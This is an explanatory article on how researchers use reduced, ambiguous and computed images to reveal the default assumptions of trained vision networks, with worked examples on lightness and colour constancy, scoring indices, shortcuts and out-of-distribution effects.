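# Testing trained vision models for hidden default assumptions with reduced and ambiguous images

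## Why a vision model needs default assumptions

A vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns information about the scene in it, such as the distance to each point or the shade of grey of a wall. Most are now neural networks, which get their behaviour from large collections of examples rather than rules written by a programmer. An image almost never contains enough information to determine the scene that produced it. The model has to fill the gap with default assumptions, which are things it treats as true of the scene when the image does not determine them. Plausible examples are that the lighting is uniform, that the camera is level, or that light comes from above, which people also seem to assume.

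Ordinary accuracy tests are bad at exposing default assumptions. A photograph of a kitchen is full of cues, which are features that carry information about the scene, as a cast shadow does about the lighting. The cues mostly agree, so a model can get the right answer with help from any of them. To expose the defaults, researchers use impoverished or ambiguous probes. An impoverished probe is a test image in which they have removed cues or made them uninformative. An ambiguous probe is an image that two or more different scenes explain about equally well. Both work because a scene has more unknowns than its image has measurements.

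### One measurement, two unknowns

Take a single grey patch in a photograph. It could be pale paper in shadow or dark paper in sunlight. For a matte surface, and in suitable units,

luminance = reflectance × illuminance.

Luminance is the amount of light that travels from a patch of surface to the camera. Reflectance is the share of incoming light that the patch reflects, a number between 0 and 1, and illuminance is the amount of light that falls on it. If the camera records a luminance of 18, the patch could be paper that reflects 90% of the light under 20 units of illuminance, or paper that reflects 9% under 200 units. Reflectance cannot exceed 1, so the illuminance must be at least 18, but infinitely many combinations remain.

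People cope with this all the time. Adelson points out in *Lightness Perception and Lightness Illusions* that a grey surface can have a much higher luminance in sunlight than in shade and still look grey. Vision scientists call this ability lightness constancy, or colour constancy when the colour of the light changes.

Adding patches to an image is not enough to separate reflectance from light. Allred and Brainard (2013), in *A Bayesian model of lightness perception that incorporates spatial variation*, studied checkerboards of 25 squares in which the light could differ from square to square. Each square has an unknown reflectance and an unknown light level, so there are 50 unknowns but only 25 luminances. Assuming that the same light falls on every square reduces the unknowns to 26, but this is already a default assumption. It still doesn't give a unique solution, because doubling the light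 and halving every reflectance leaves the image unchanged.

The same problem arises in each of the three colour channels. A camera records a red, a green and a blue value at each location, so *n* locations yield 3*n* measurements. Cardei, Funt and Barnard (2002), in *Estimating the scene illumination chromaticity by using a neural network*, count 3*n* + 3 unknowns, three for the surface at each location and three for the colour of the light (the illuminant). Ten locations give 30 measurements for 33 unknowns. Adding locations doesn't help, because each one adds three unknowns along with its three measurements.

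This count understates the problem, because a real surface reflects a different share of the light at each wavelength, and three numbers summarize that only crudely. *Bayesian color constancy* (Brainard and Freeman, 1997) uses 31 wavelength bands, so ten surfaces under one light leave 341 unknowns for the same 30 measurements. *Color Constancy* (Foster, 2011), a review of the field, repeats Maloney and Wandell's 1986 conclusion that colour constancy is impossible without some restriction on which surfaces and lights can occur, and this restriction has to come from outside the image.

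### Bayes' rule and the pull toward the prior

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how outside knowledge and image should combine. The outside knowledge takes the form of a prior, a probability distribution over scenes before anyone has looked at the image. The likelihood is the probability of getting this image from a given scene. Multiplying them gives the posterior, the probability of each scene once the image is in:

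p(scene | image) ∝ p(image | scene) × p(scene).

Suppose that only the two scenes above are possible, and that the prior puts 75% on dark paper in sunlight and 25% on pale paper in shadow. Both produce a luminance of exactly 18, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior is just the prior again, 75 to 25. Now let the photograph show a soft dark border near the patch, of the kind that shadows leave. Say such borders turn up in 90% of images of shaded patches and in 10% of images of sunlit ones. The products are 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for pale paper and 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for dark paper. Divide each by their sum, 0.3, and pale paper in shadow now has 75%. The cue has overturned the prior. Weaker borders do less:

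| Border appears with shaded / sunlit patches | Pale paper in shadow | Dark paper in sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 75% | 25% |
| 75% / 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% / 40% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% / 50% | 25% | 75% |

In the last row, the border is still in the picture but carries no information, so the answer is the same as the prior. Continuous quantities behave the same way. If the prior for reflectance centres on 0.4, the cues in the image point to 0.8, and both are bell curves of equal width, the best estimate is 0.6. If the image evidence is noisier, with three times the variance of the prior, the estimate drops to 0.5.

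A similar pull appears in human colour vision. Objects with a typical colour still look slightly that colour when they are physically grey. *A Bayesian Model of the Memory Colour Effect* (Witzel, Olkkonen and Gegenfurtner, 2018) models this effect using the typical colours as priors, without fitting any free parameters. The model predicted roughly the right size of effect for photographs of objects, but it predicted the differences between objects only to some extent.

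The checkerboard model of Allred and Brainard is an extreme case, because it treats luminance as free of noise. The likelihood therefore only rules out combinations of surface reflectance and illumination that do not multiply to the observed luminance, and the prior determines the choice among the rest. The prior treats reflectance as independent of illumination and allows illumination to vary more slowly across the board than reflectance does. The model accounted for the effect of overall changes in luminance on people's judgements, but for only some of the finer detail. Allred and Brainard chose the prior's five parameters to fit those same judgements, so the fitted prior would explain the behaviour but is weaker evidence of what people assume than an independent measurement. The same caution applies to inferring a network's prior from its answers.

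A prior does not dictate a single answer. Brainard and Freeman illustrate this with one observed number, *y* = *ab* = 1, where *a* and *b* can each lie anywhere between 0 and 4 with equal probability. The posterior is a curved ridge of equally high points along *ab* = 1, so no single pair is the most probable. Averaging over the posterior gives *a* = *b* = 1.3, whose product is 1.69 rather than the observed 1. Their own rule chooses the neighbourhood containing the most probability, which is near (1, 1), where the ridge is widest. People often describe a default assumption as the peak or the mean of a prior. The two descriptions give different results here, and which one a model's output resembles depends partly on how its designers penalise errors.

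### Defaults by hand and defaults from data

Long before large networks, engineers wrote default assumptions into their software. The grey-world rule, for example, assumes that the surfaces in a scene average out to grey. If the mean red, green and blue values of a photograph are 120, 100 and 80, the rule attributes the excess red to the light and rescales the three channels until their means match. Foster notes that the average need not be grey, as long as it is known. The rule works well when the surfaces are an unbiased sample of surfaces in general. It fails on a photograph of a brick wall, because reddish surfaces and reddish light shift the average in the same way.

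The other classic rule is the brightest-patch rule ("bright is white"), which takes the highest value in each colour channel as the colour of the light. It fails if the brightest thing in view is a yellow car, or if overexposure has cut off the highest values. Foster places grey-world and the brightest-patch rule at opposite ends of a continuum, according to how much weight they give brighter surfaces, and describes Bayes' rule as a generalisation of grey-world. A Bayesian model shares grey-world's weakness and can fail just as badly if its prior centres on the wrong average surface.

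Nobody writes the rule for a neural network. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output, the numbers at the end of the chain, comes close to the correct answers for a training set of inputs. In an early abstract, *Modelling Color Constancy with Neural Networks*, Cardei, Funt and Barnard (1997) wrote that, unlike the older algorithms, their network had no explicit constraints and learned all its rules from the artificial scenes in its training set.

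Their later network's inputs record whether each colour occurs in the image, but not its brightness or position. The network has two intermediate layers, of about 200 and 40 units, and two output numbers that give the colour of the light. The training scenes combined 260 measured surfaces with 98 measured lights. On 48 real photographs, the average error was 0.059 (a distance on a colour chart), compared with 0.071 for grey-world and 0.075 for brightest-patch.

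Every surface in the artificial training scenes was matte, so the network had in effect learned to assume that surfaces don't shine. When Cardei and colleagues added random amounts of glossy reflection to those scenes, the error on the same photographs fell to 0.044. The network had picked up the matte default from its training set without anyone intending it, and the problem was discovered only through poor results on real images.

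The network also received random subsets of the colours in a single photograph, and its error shrank as the subsets grew from 4 colours to 32. This would be expected if fewer colours make an image less informative. It does not quite demonstrate a pull toward the prior, since larger errors could be in any direction.

Current networks take in whole images and have far more layers. Many contain an encoder, which turns the image into a long list of numbers for later parts to use. Those numbers and the ones in the intermediate layers make up the network's internal activity, and they are unlabeled. In *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) note that networks have become good at estimating reflectance, but little is known about how they do it.

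### Shortcuts and response habits

Not everything a network learns from its training set is a default assumption. A shortcut, for example, is a feature that predicts the answer in the training set but not elsewhere. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses roughly this working definition, describing shortcut learning as high accuracy on data like the training data and failure when the data change, and notes that the field has no agreed formal definition.

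In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a shortcut by linking the category of a photograph to its JPEG compression. They assigned each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one of 22 compression settings, and varied how often the photographs in a category had that setting. Compression leaves traces in the pixels that people hardly notice. To test whether a network had picked up these traces, the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier to predict the compression setting from its internal activity. The classifier did better when the link between category and compression was stronger. Strong links also made the network worse at recognising ordinary photographs and better at recognising test photographs with the same link. The researchers found weaker links of this kind in the standard training collections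 too, so the effect does not depend on deliberate manipulation.

Failure on new data alone doesn't reliably identify a shortcut, because a reasonable prior also fails when the world changes, as grey-world does in front of the brick wall. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) offer a better test, which is to check what the learned regularity depends on and whether the visual evidence still affects the answer. They took models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos and, before training them further, discarded every question that the original model could answer without the video. Training raised accuracy on similar held-out questions from 49.1% to 89.6%, but accuracy *without* the video also rose, from 19.3% to 49.8%. On a different test, with freely worded options, accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1% while accuracy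 without it rose from 21.3% to 38.3%. The model had learned a way to answer from text, and the video helped it less than before.

Shin and colleagues conclude that this is a shortcut and not a useful prior. That seems right insofar as the model loses use of the video. But the regularity also raises text-only accuracy by 17 points on an unfamiliar test, so it evidently holds to some extent outside the training set. The distinction between a shortcut and a useful prior is therefore less clear than the definitions suggest.

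A response habit is cruder than either: it is a tendency to give a particular answer whatever the image shows, such as the first option in a list. To guard against lucky guesses of this sort, Shin and colleagues asked each question three times with the options in a new order. Habits can also score surprisingly well. In the colour experiment of Cardei and colleagues, naming the same standard light for every photograph gave an error of 0.090, compared with 0.075 for the brightest-patch rule. Human studies have a version of the problem. Foster describes an experiment in which shuffling the colours around a patch altered people's criterion for reporting a change, but not their ability to detect one or their constancy index, which measures how well their judgements follow the surface.

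Suppose a model answers "dark paper" for the grey patch. If that answer comes from a default about sunlight, adding a clear shadow border should change it. If the model instead learned to associate dark paper with heavy compression, because the dark papers in its training set happened to come from one camera, recompressing the image should change the answer even though the paper and the light stay the same. If the model simply favours the first option, swapping the options will change the answer.

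### Reduced viewing conditions

Vision scientists were taking cues away from people long before anyone tried it on networks. They speak of reduced viewing conditions when an observer sees less than usual, such as through one eye or in an otherwise dark room. In *The size-distance scaling of real objects and afterimages*, Millard, Sperandio and Chouinard (2025) had twenty people judge the size and distance of rings at ten distances between about 2 and 6 metres, with both eyes, with one eye, and in complete darkness. The real rings grew with distance so that their image in the eye stayed the same size. To remove stray cues, the experiment used a screen whose black pixels emit no light, and white noise in headphones kept people from hearing it slide to its next position. Half the trials used afterimages, the rings people still see after staring at a bright one. With both eyes open, judgements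 of real rings and afterimages followed the normal relation between size and distance. With one eye or in the dark, judgements of afterimages strayed from it more than judgements of real rings did.

Testing under reduced conditions is useful because the errors can follow a pattern that points to the default assumption. *Perception of distance during self-motion depends on the brain's internal model* describes how people in the dark see a dim target where their line of sight meets an invisible, curved ground surface, rather than at a random distance. It is as if the visual system assumed a floor when none was visible.

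Applying the method to networks is complicated because removing enough cues makes an image out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found across eight datasets that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often move toward a constant value. This value is close to the best answer possible without using the input, which for a network trained to minimise squared error is the average of the training answers. They explain that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker activity in the later layers, so fixed terms that do not depend on the input dominate the output. Exceptions include images deliberately altered to mislead a network, and Kang and colleagues do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs.

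When an image carries no information, a Bayesian estimate equals the average of the training answers. A network whose signal has merely faded can also output that average, so on a nearly blank image it can look the same as a network that combines evidence with a prior. Images that stay close to the training data and lose one cue at a time have a better chance of distinguishing the two networks.

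## How a probe is designed, and what a constancy score leaves out

Studies of lightness and colour usually report a constancy index, which is 0 when judgements follow the light reaching the eye or camera and 1 when they follow the surface. The index is good for identifying the cues a model relies on, but much worse at revealing what the model assumes without them. In one common kind of experiment, the default assumption does not affect the score at all.

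### Scoring constancy

In a lightness-matching experiment, an observer sees a reference patch under one light and adjusts a second patch, under another light, until the two look the same shade of grey. Call the reflectance of the reference patch *r*₁ and the reflectance the observer chooses *r*ₘ, and call the illuminances at the two patches *i*₁ and *i*ₘ. An observer with no constancy would simply equate the luminances, which means choosing *r*₀ = *r*₁*i*₁/*i*ₘ. The Thouless ratio, which Flachot and colleagues use for both people and networks, measures how far the actual choice lies from *r*₀ toward *r*₁:

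τ = (log *r*ₘ − log *r*₀) / (log *r*₁ − log *r*₀).

Suppose the reference has a reflectance of 0.4 and the second patch gets four times as much light. Then *r*₀ is 0.1. An observer who chooses 0.4 has τ = 1, one who chooses 0.1 has τ = 0, and one who chooses 0.2 has τ = 0.5. The formula uses logarithms because perceived lightness rises more slowly than reflectance.

Rearranging the formula gives

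log *r*ₘ = log *r*₁ + (τ − 1)(log *i*ₘ − log *i*₁).

If τ is constant, a plot of log match against log illuminance is a straight line with slope τ − 1, which is 0 for perfect constancy and −1 for no constancy. Flachot and colleagues fit this line across several light levels instead of relying on a single match. Because a network can't adjust the second patch itself, they ran theirs on images with a range of reflectances at that patch. The match was the reflectance at which the network's output was the same for both patches.

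Colour needs a slightly different index, because a judgement can be wrong in more than one direction. Weiss, Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2017), in *Determinants of Colour Constancy and the Blue Bias*, compare two versions. Let A be the colour of the light that a grey surface reflects under neutral illumination, B the colour it reflects under a coloured illuminant, and C the colour that an observer under the coloured illuminant calls grey. The colour constancy index is

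CCI = 1 − |C − B| / |A − B|,

where the bars stand for distance on a colour chart. The Brunswik ratio instead projects C onto the line from A to B and divides the distance from A to the projected point by the distance from A to B.

Suppose A and B are 10 units apart, and the observer's grey lies 8 units along the line from A to B and 3 units to one side. The colour constancy index is 0.64 and the Brunswik ratio is 0.8. If the observer's grey instead overshoots to 12 units along the line, the index is 0.8 and the ratio is 1.2. Any deviation, including random noise, lowers the colour constancy index, so noisy real data can't reach 1. Noise doesn't bias the Brunswik ratio, which *Color constancy in real-world settings* considers the ratio's main advantage. *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) also uses an index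 that can exceed 100%.

The Brunswik ratio ignores the 3 units to the side, which is fine if they are noise. But if every judgement shifts to the same side whatever the illuminant, the shift could well come from a default assumption about the light. The shift does lower the colour constancy index, but the index doesn't record its direction.

### Why a match can miss the default

Lightness matching has a more serious problem, which a small illustrative model makes clear. Suppose a network estimates the illuminance at a patch by mixing the true value *I*, which it gets from cues, with a default value *I*₀:

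log (estimated illuminance) = *w* log *I* + (1 − *w*) log *I*₀.

The weight *w* is 1 when the cues fully determine the light and 0 when there are no cues. To get reflectance, the network divides the luminance by this estimate. Luminance is *rI*, so

log (reported reflectance) = log *r* + (1 − *w*)(log *I* − log *I*₀).

The reported grey is too pale when the light is brighter than the default and too dark when it is dimmer. In a match, the two reported reflectances are equal:

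log *r*ₘ + (1 − *w*)(log *i*ₘ − log *I*₀) = log *r*₁ + (1 − *w*)(log *i*₁ − log *I*₀).

The same *I*₀ term appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

log *r*ₘ = log *r*₁ − (1 − *w*)(log *i*ₘ − log *i*₁).

This is the Thouless line with τ = *w*. The score measures how much weight the network gives to cues and contains no trace of the default. With *w* = 0.8, a reference reflectance of 0.4 and illuminances of 1 and 4, the match is about 0.30 for any value of *I*₀:

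| Default illuminance *I*₀ | Reported reflectance of both patches | Match | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.8 |

A uniform field, an image with a luminance of 0.4 everywhere, contains no cues, so *w* = 0 and the network outputs a reflectance of 0.4/*I*₀. This is 0.4 if the default is 1 and 0.2 if the default is 2, so the difference that the match hid is now a factor of two.

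A real network may not work this way, and the default cancels exactly only if *w* is the same at both patches. If the reference patch is in a shadow where cues are poorer, and its weight is 0.6 while the other patch's is 0.8, the match becomes 0.30 for a default of 1 and 0.26 for a default of 2. But if the weights stay constant as the light changes, the default only moves the whole line up or down. The slope is still −0.2, so τ computed from the slope is 0.8 in both cases. A Thouless ratio computed this way does not measure the line's height, so it gives no information about the default.

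An ordinary accuracy test has a different weakness. It can miss a default when the test images come from the same source as the training data. A network that minimises squared error tends to end up with a default near the average of its training data, so on such images the default is right on average and its errors cancel out. Suppose the training and test scenes have illuminances of 0.5, 1 and 2 in equal numbers, with *I*₀ = 1 and *w* = 0.8. A surface with a reflectance of 0.4 comes out as 0.35, 0.40 and 0.46, which looks like ordinary scatter. If the test illuminances are 2, 4 and 8 instead, the same surface comes out too pale every time, at 0.46, 0.53 and 0.61. In this model the error is zero when the illuminance equals the default, so a tester can find *I*₀ without removing any cues by varying the illuminance over a wide enough range.

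Human experiments show why an absolute judgement is useful. Weiss and colleagues asked 16 people to adjust a patch in the middle of a chequered display until it looked grey, under one neutral and 40 coloured illuminants. Because observers were not comparing two patches, their own assumptions about neutral light could not cancel out. Nearly all the average settings were closer to one particular daylight blue than the illuminant was, and even the settings under neutral light shifted slightly toward blue. Average constancy was perfect when the light was that blue. In a separate experiment, 30 people named the colour of the illuminated background. Some called bluish backgrounds grey or white, but nobody did so for other hues. These results fit a default assumption that light is somewhat blue. Weiss and colleagues also checked whether uneven sensitivity to colour could explain the shift, but the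 shift was much larger than the corresponding one in people's thresholds for detecting colour.

### Kinds of probe

An absolute judgement reveals a default only if the image makes the model rely on that default. The most direct way to do this is to **remove a cue**. Flachot and colleagues removed the cast shadows from a floor by taking the floor from a second image without the lamp that cast them, scaling it to the same mean brightness, and pasting it in. Comparing a model's answers before and after the edit shows whether it used the cue and which way its answers move without it. But a missing cue may still give the model information. A floor without shadows is normal on an overcast day, so the model could be treating the edited image as evidence of diffuse light.

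**Silencing a cue** means keeping the feature in the image but holding it constant. In the virtual scenes of Heidari-Gorji and colleagues, the object to be judged could sit on a leaf that sent the same colour to the camera under every illuminant. The object still has visible surroundings, so the image is closer to the training data than one with a hole in their place. The drop in the constancy index measures how much weight the model gives to the colour next to the object.

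A silenced cue can still affect a model's answers, so silencing it does not necessarily reveal the default. The leaf carries no information for the experimenter, who knows that its colour never changes. But the model learned its weights from scenes where such colours do change with the light, so a constant leaf is evidence for the model that the light has stayed the same. Its answers may move toward whatever light the leaf implies rather than toward its default. Repeating the test with leaves of several colours would separate the two effects, because only the leaf's effect should change with its colour.

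Experimenters can also put **cues in conflict**. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues recoloured objects in a scene so that the average colour shifted in the opposite direction to the light, while other cues still indicated the true light. This design works well for measuring the relative weight of two cues but poorly for measuring a default, because the model's answer usually lies somewhere between the cues and the default is only one more influence on it.

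A probe with **two balanced readings** comes closer to isolating the prior, because equal likelihoods leave the posterior the same as the prior, as with the grey patch. The standard example is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that can be seen in two orientations. Exact balance is hard to guarantee, so a graded series helps. In *How Long short-term memory artificial neural network, synthetic data, and fine-tuning improve the classification of raw EEG data* (2026), a study of brain recordings, twenty volunteers viewed cubes at eight levels between 0.15 and 0.85, where 0.5 is fully ambiguous and the two ends are easy to interpret.

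The same series would measure a model's prior. If the model switches from "left" to "right" at 0.5, it has no preference. If it switches at 0.6, it has a preference for "left", and the amount of evidence for "right" needed to offset that preference gives its strength. For the grey patch, the shadow border had to favour pale paper by three to one to offset the 75 to 25 prior. Researchers have begun testing reversible pictures on models that handle both images and text, as in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026).

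The last resort is an **empty input**, such as a uniform field or no image at all. In principle, this exposes the prior on its own, but the result is the hardest to interpret because the input is about as unlike a normal photograph as possible.

### Images computed to mislead

All these probes start from a researcher's idea of which images will be revealing. In *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2022) instead had a computer use an explicit Bayesian model of human vision to search for new images whose colours people would disagree about.

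A thermometer example illustrates the method. Summer highs in San Francisco average 70°, with a standard deviation of 5°, and the thermometer has random errors with a standard deviation of 2°. When it shows 100°, the best estimate of the true temperature is about 95.9°, because the prior favors lower temperatures. The puzzle search solves the reverse problem. Here that means finding the reading that would make the best estimate 100°, which is 104.8°.

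The scenes in the colour puzzles contained pencil erasers in two colours under a single light. The model's prior centred the light on a colour temperature of 6,500 kelvin, roughly neutral daylight, and treated all eraser colours as equally likely. The program adjusted the light and the erasers step by step to make the model's estimates as wrong as possible. At each step it calculated how a small change in the scene would alter the estimates, which is the "differentiating" in the paper's title.

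Most of the 30 random starts led to one of three kinds of image. Chandra and colleagues chose two of each kind by hand, mixed them with control images that scored poorly on the search criterion, and asked 60 people online to report the colours with a colour picker. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 35 sets of answers. The reported colours varied widely in hue for the computed images but clustered tightly for the controls.

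This success is slightly odd, because a model with one fixed prior predicts a single wrong answer, not a spread of answers. Chandra and colleagues argue that the images mislead people whose priors resemble the model's, while people with other priors see the true colours. The spread fits this explanation, but images that were merely hard to judge would also produce one. Some participants reported quite different colours with high confidence, which counts against guessing. Asking the same people what light they thought was falling on the erasers would be a more direct test.

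The same kind of search could distinguish between two candidate defaults in a network. A researcher would write a Bayesian model for each default, search for images on which the two models' answers differ most, and show those images to the network. A few such images might settle the question even if hundreds of photographs could not. The quality of the images would depend on the models, though. When Chandra and colleagues searched for faces whose expression seems to change with the direction of the light, only about 10 of 100 runs produced images that looked convincing to them. Runs failed most often because the model didn't match human perception, for example because it coped with strange lighting better than people do. Their method also can't yet handle all-or-nothing variables, such as which of two regions is the figure and which is the background.

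### From output to answer

The read-out, the procedure that turns a model's output into an answer, can hide a default just as a match does. An absolute estimate avoids this. The network of Flachot and colleagues has a second output, a map of illuminance, so a tester can look at its estimate of the light directly. Many networks have no such output, and some output only relative values, which lack the overall scale needed to recover *I*₀.

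Forced choice, in which the model has to pick from a fixed list, is easier to administer, but its results are also easier to misread. Chandra and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone in which people could often pick out the wrong label that a network had given to a deliberately misleading image. But those people were choosing from a short list, which doesn't show that they would have seen the image that way unprompted. Similarly, a model that picks "lit from the left" over "lit from the right" may have had no estimate of the light's direction until the question required one.

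Having a network choose among objects can also exaggerate tiny differences in its output. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues used five objects, ranging from one with the correct surface colour to one that only sent the same light to the camera. They calculated the constancy index by interpolating between the original colours of the two objects whose estimated colours were closest to the correct grey. When the network assigned nearly the same colour to all five, a trivial difference in output could change the index a lot, and they report this instability for one of their conditions. It would be sensible to publish the estimated colours along with any index of this type.

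An averaged answer can mislead when an image has two readings. A network that minimises squared error and splits its probability equally between two distances will output a distance in the middle, where there may be nothing. The models of Chandra and colleagues avoid this by sampling many possible scenes for one image, in proportion to their probability, so two rival readings appear as two clusters. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) takes another approach, with a network that generates images. It looks for human perceptual biases in the network's loss, the error score that training reduces, so the network doesn't have to answer a question.

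Finally, a tester can train a simple classifier to read an answer from the network's internal activity, but the classifier may learn the answer by itself. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives an example in which the task is to tell stripes of constant width from their background. For the six networks listed, classifiers trained on natural images got between 59% and 65% right on the stripes, while classifiers trained on the stripes themselves got between 86% and 92%. The higher scores show that the networks' activity contains enough information to separate the two regions. Only the lower scores are evidence about a default, because those classifiers had to apply what they had learned about figures in natural images to the stripes.

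### Controls

Those lower scores are hard to judge without a baseline. Guessing from position in the image alone got 49.6% of the stripe task right, so 59% is a modest effect. The baseline differs by task. Choosing at random among five objects is right 20% of the time, but always giving the most common answer can do much better if the answers are unbalanced.

Flachot and colleagues recommend a related control, a condition in which good performance should be impossible. They built one by removing every intended cue to the light. A network that still shows constancy in this condition must be using something the designers overlooked, such as a trace left by the rendering software.

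Mirroring an image helps distinguish a default assumption from a response habit. If a model assumes that light comes from the left, it should report a disc that is bright on the left as a bump and the mirror image as a dent. A model with a habit of answering "bump" will give that answer for both images. Mirroring doesn't work for every probe. With the Necker cube, a model that prefers left-facing cubes and a model that habitually answers "left" will both answer "left" before and after the flip. It is better there to change the question, for example by asking which corner is nearer, so that the same reading requires a different word.

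A matched image without the ambiguity tests whether the model can do the task at all. If it can't report the orientation of the clear cubes at 0.15 and 0.85, its answers at 0.5 are not evidence of a preference. Matching also matters when a probe changes several things at once. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning approaches* (2025), a study of a visual area of the brain, compared shaded solid objects with flat versions that had the same outline and average luminance. Some of the flat versions also contained noise or random blobs. A response that occurs only for the shaded object can't be due to its outline or average luminance, and the blobs make it less likely that any texture would produce the same response.

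### The out-of-distribution objection

The main objection to this approach is that a probe is an out-of-distribution input. Training constrains a network's output on images like those in the training set and leaves it largely unconstrained elsewhere. On this view, the network's output for a uniform field is an arbitrary extrapolation, and calling it an assumption about the light overinterprets it. The composite images of Flachot and colleagues illustrate the problem, since a floor without shadows next to brightly lit objects may be physically impossible.

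The drift toward a constant that Kang and colleagues observed counts against the "arbitrary" part of the objection. But their results also strengthen the objection in another form, because the constant depends on how the designers scored errors. In one of their experiments, a network with ten image classes predicted the reward for naming each class or for abstaining. A correct name earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. Without any information from the image, the expected reward is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstained more often as the images got noisier. An ordinary classifier kept naming classes on the same images, because its training didn't reward abstaining.

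One way to tell a default from an arbitrary extrapolation is to look for consistency over many probes. A default should stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the size of the image, the shape of the objects or the random starting weights of the network, whereas an arbitrary extrapolation should vary with them. Consistency isn't enough, though, because a network whose internal signal has faded also gives consistent answers.

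Uniform fields of different luminance can distinguish a network that assumes a default illumination from one that has reverted to its average training answer. In the illustrative model with *I*₀ = 2, fields with luminances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 produce reflectance estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. A full Bayesian model's estimates would also rise, but less steeply, because it can attribute part of the extra luminance to brighter light. A network that has reverted to its average answer would report the same reflectance for all three fields. The evidence for a default would be stronger if the same *I*₀ also predicted the network's errors on ordinary photographs taken in unusually bright or dim light, because the strangeness of the image could not explain those errors.

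Another way to answer this objection is to remove the cues gradually. Suppose a surface has a reflectance of 0.4 under an illuminance of 4, and the default is again 2. As the weight on the cues falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the reported reflectance should rise from 0.40 to 0.46, 0.57, 0.70 and 0.80. If the answers follow this path from the first, barely altered images, the final value probably comes from a process that also operates on normal images. If they stay the same and then jump when the last cue disappears, novelty is the more likely cause. A smooth path is not enough evidence of a default, because the drift toward a constant is also gradual, so the path must also end at the value that the default predicts.

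Testers could publish a strangeness score for each step of the series, using the method of Kang and colleagues. They trained a small, weak classifier to tell test images from training images and used its average confidence as the score, which runs from 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable to 1 when they are easy to separate. If the model's answers shift while the score is still close to 0.5, the shift would be difficult to dismiss as a reaction to unfamiliar images.

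The strongest reply is to retrain the network on changed data and see whether the default changes. The change to the data has to be selective, because the constant that Kang and colleagues describe also depends on the training data. Suppose the experimenter doubles the illuminance in every training scene but keeps the surfaces the same. If the network has a default about the light, *I*₀ should go from 1 to 2, and the reported reflectance of a uniform field with a luminance of 0.4 should fall from 0.4 to 0.2. A faded network should report the same average reflectance as before, since the surfaces haven't changed. Arbitrary extrapolation doesn't predict a shift of any particular size.

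Most people who test large commercial models cannot retrain them, because they have neither the training data nor the computing budget. Retraining is practical for small networks that learn from computer-generated scenes, where the experimenter sets how bright the lights are and how pale the surfaces are.

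## Networks trained on artificial scenes and lightness illusions

In *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, Corney and Lotto (2007) trained fifty small networks on computer-generated scenes to judge shades of grey under uneven light, then showed them the textbook figures in which people misjudge a shade of grey. The networks made many of the same errors, although their training had included neither the figures nor any human answers. Corney and Lotto took this to mean that lightness illusions come from past experience of ambiguous images. The errors depended on the scenes used in training, but it is much less clear that they depended on anything like an estimate of the lighting.

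### A world of dead leaves

The scenes came from the "dead leaves" algorithm, which drops overlapping discs onto a plane. Most of the discs are small and a few are large, which gives the images some of the statistics of natural photographs. Each disc had a random reflectance between 0 and 1. A second map, made of larger discs and heavily blurred, supplied the illuminance, also between 0 and 1, so illuminance changed more gradually than reflectance, which changed abruptly. Multiplying the two maps point by point gave the luminances. The network received only the luminances, in a square of 20 by 20 pixels, and had to report the reflectance at the centre.

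In a fifth of the scenes, Corney and Lotto put a second layer in front of the first, as when someone looks out through branches or a window frame. This layer consisted of random horizontal and vertical strips that covered about 10% of the image and had their own surfaces and light. These are the "3-D" scenes, although the network still got a flat image.

Each network was tiny, with 400 inputs, four intermediate units and one output. An intermediate unit takes a weighted sum of all 400 luminances and passes it through an S-shaped curve, and the output unit does the same with the four results. After training on 20,000 scenes, the networks had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.171 on 10,000 new ones. If reflectances are evenly spread between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would give an error of about 0.29, so the networks had learned something useful but were far from perfect. The error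 rose to 0.20 when the background and the light were both uniform. People's lightness constancy also gets worse in such plain scenes.

### Brightness contrast

A grey patch looks darker on a white background than on a black one, an effect called brightness contrast. The usual explanation in terms of lighting is that bright surroundings suggest strong light, so a patch that reflects so little of it must be dark, whereas dark surroundings suggest weak light, so the same patch must be pale.

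Corney and Lotto showed their networks a patch with a luminance of 0.5 on uniform surrounds from 0 to 1. The networks overestimated the patch by 0.36 on the darkest surrounds and underestimated it by 0.17 on the lightest. Human brightness contrast is lopsided in the same way. Corney and Lotto explain this by noting that neither reflectance nor illuminance can exceed 1. A luminance of 0.7 requires a reflectance of at least 0.7, while a luminance of 0.1 allows anything from 0.1 to 1. Dark regions are therefore more ambiguous and tend to produce larger errors.

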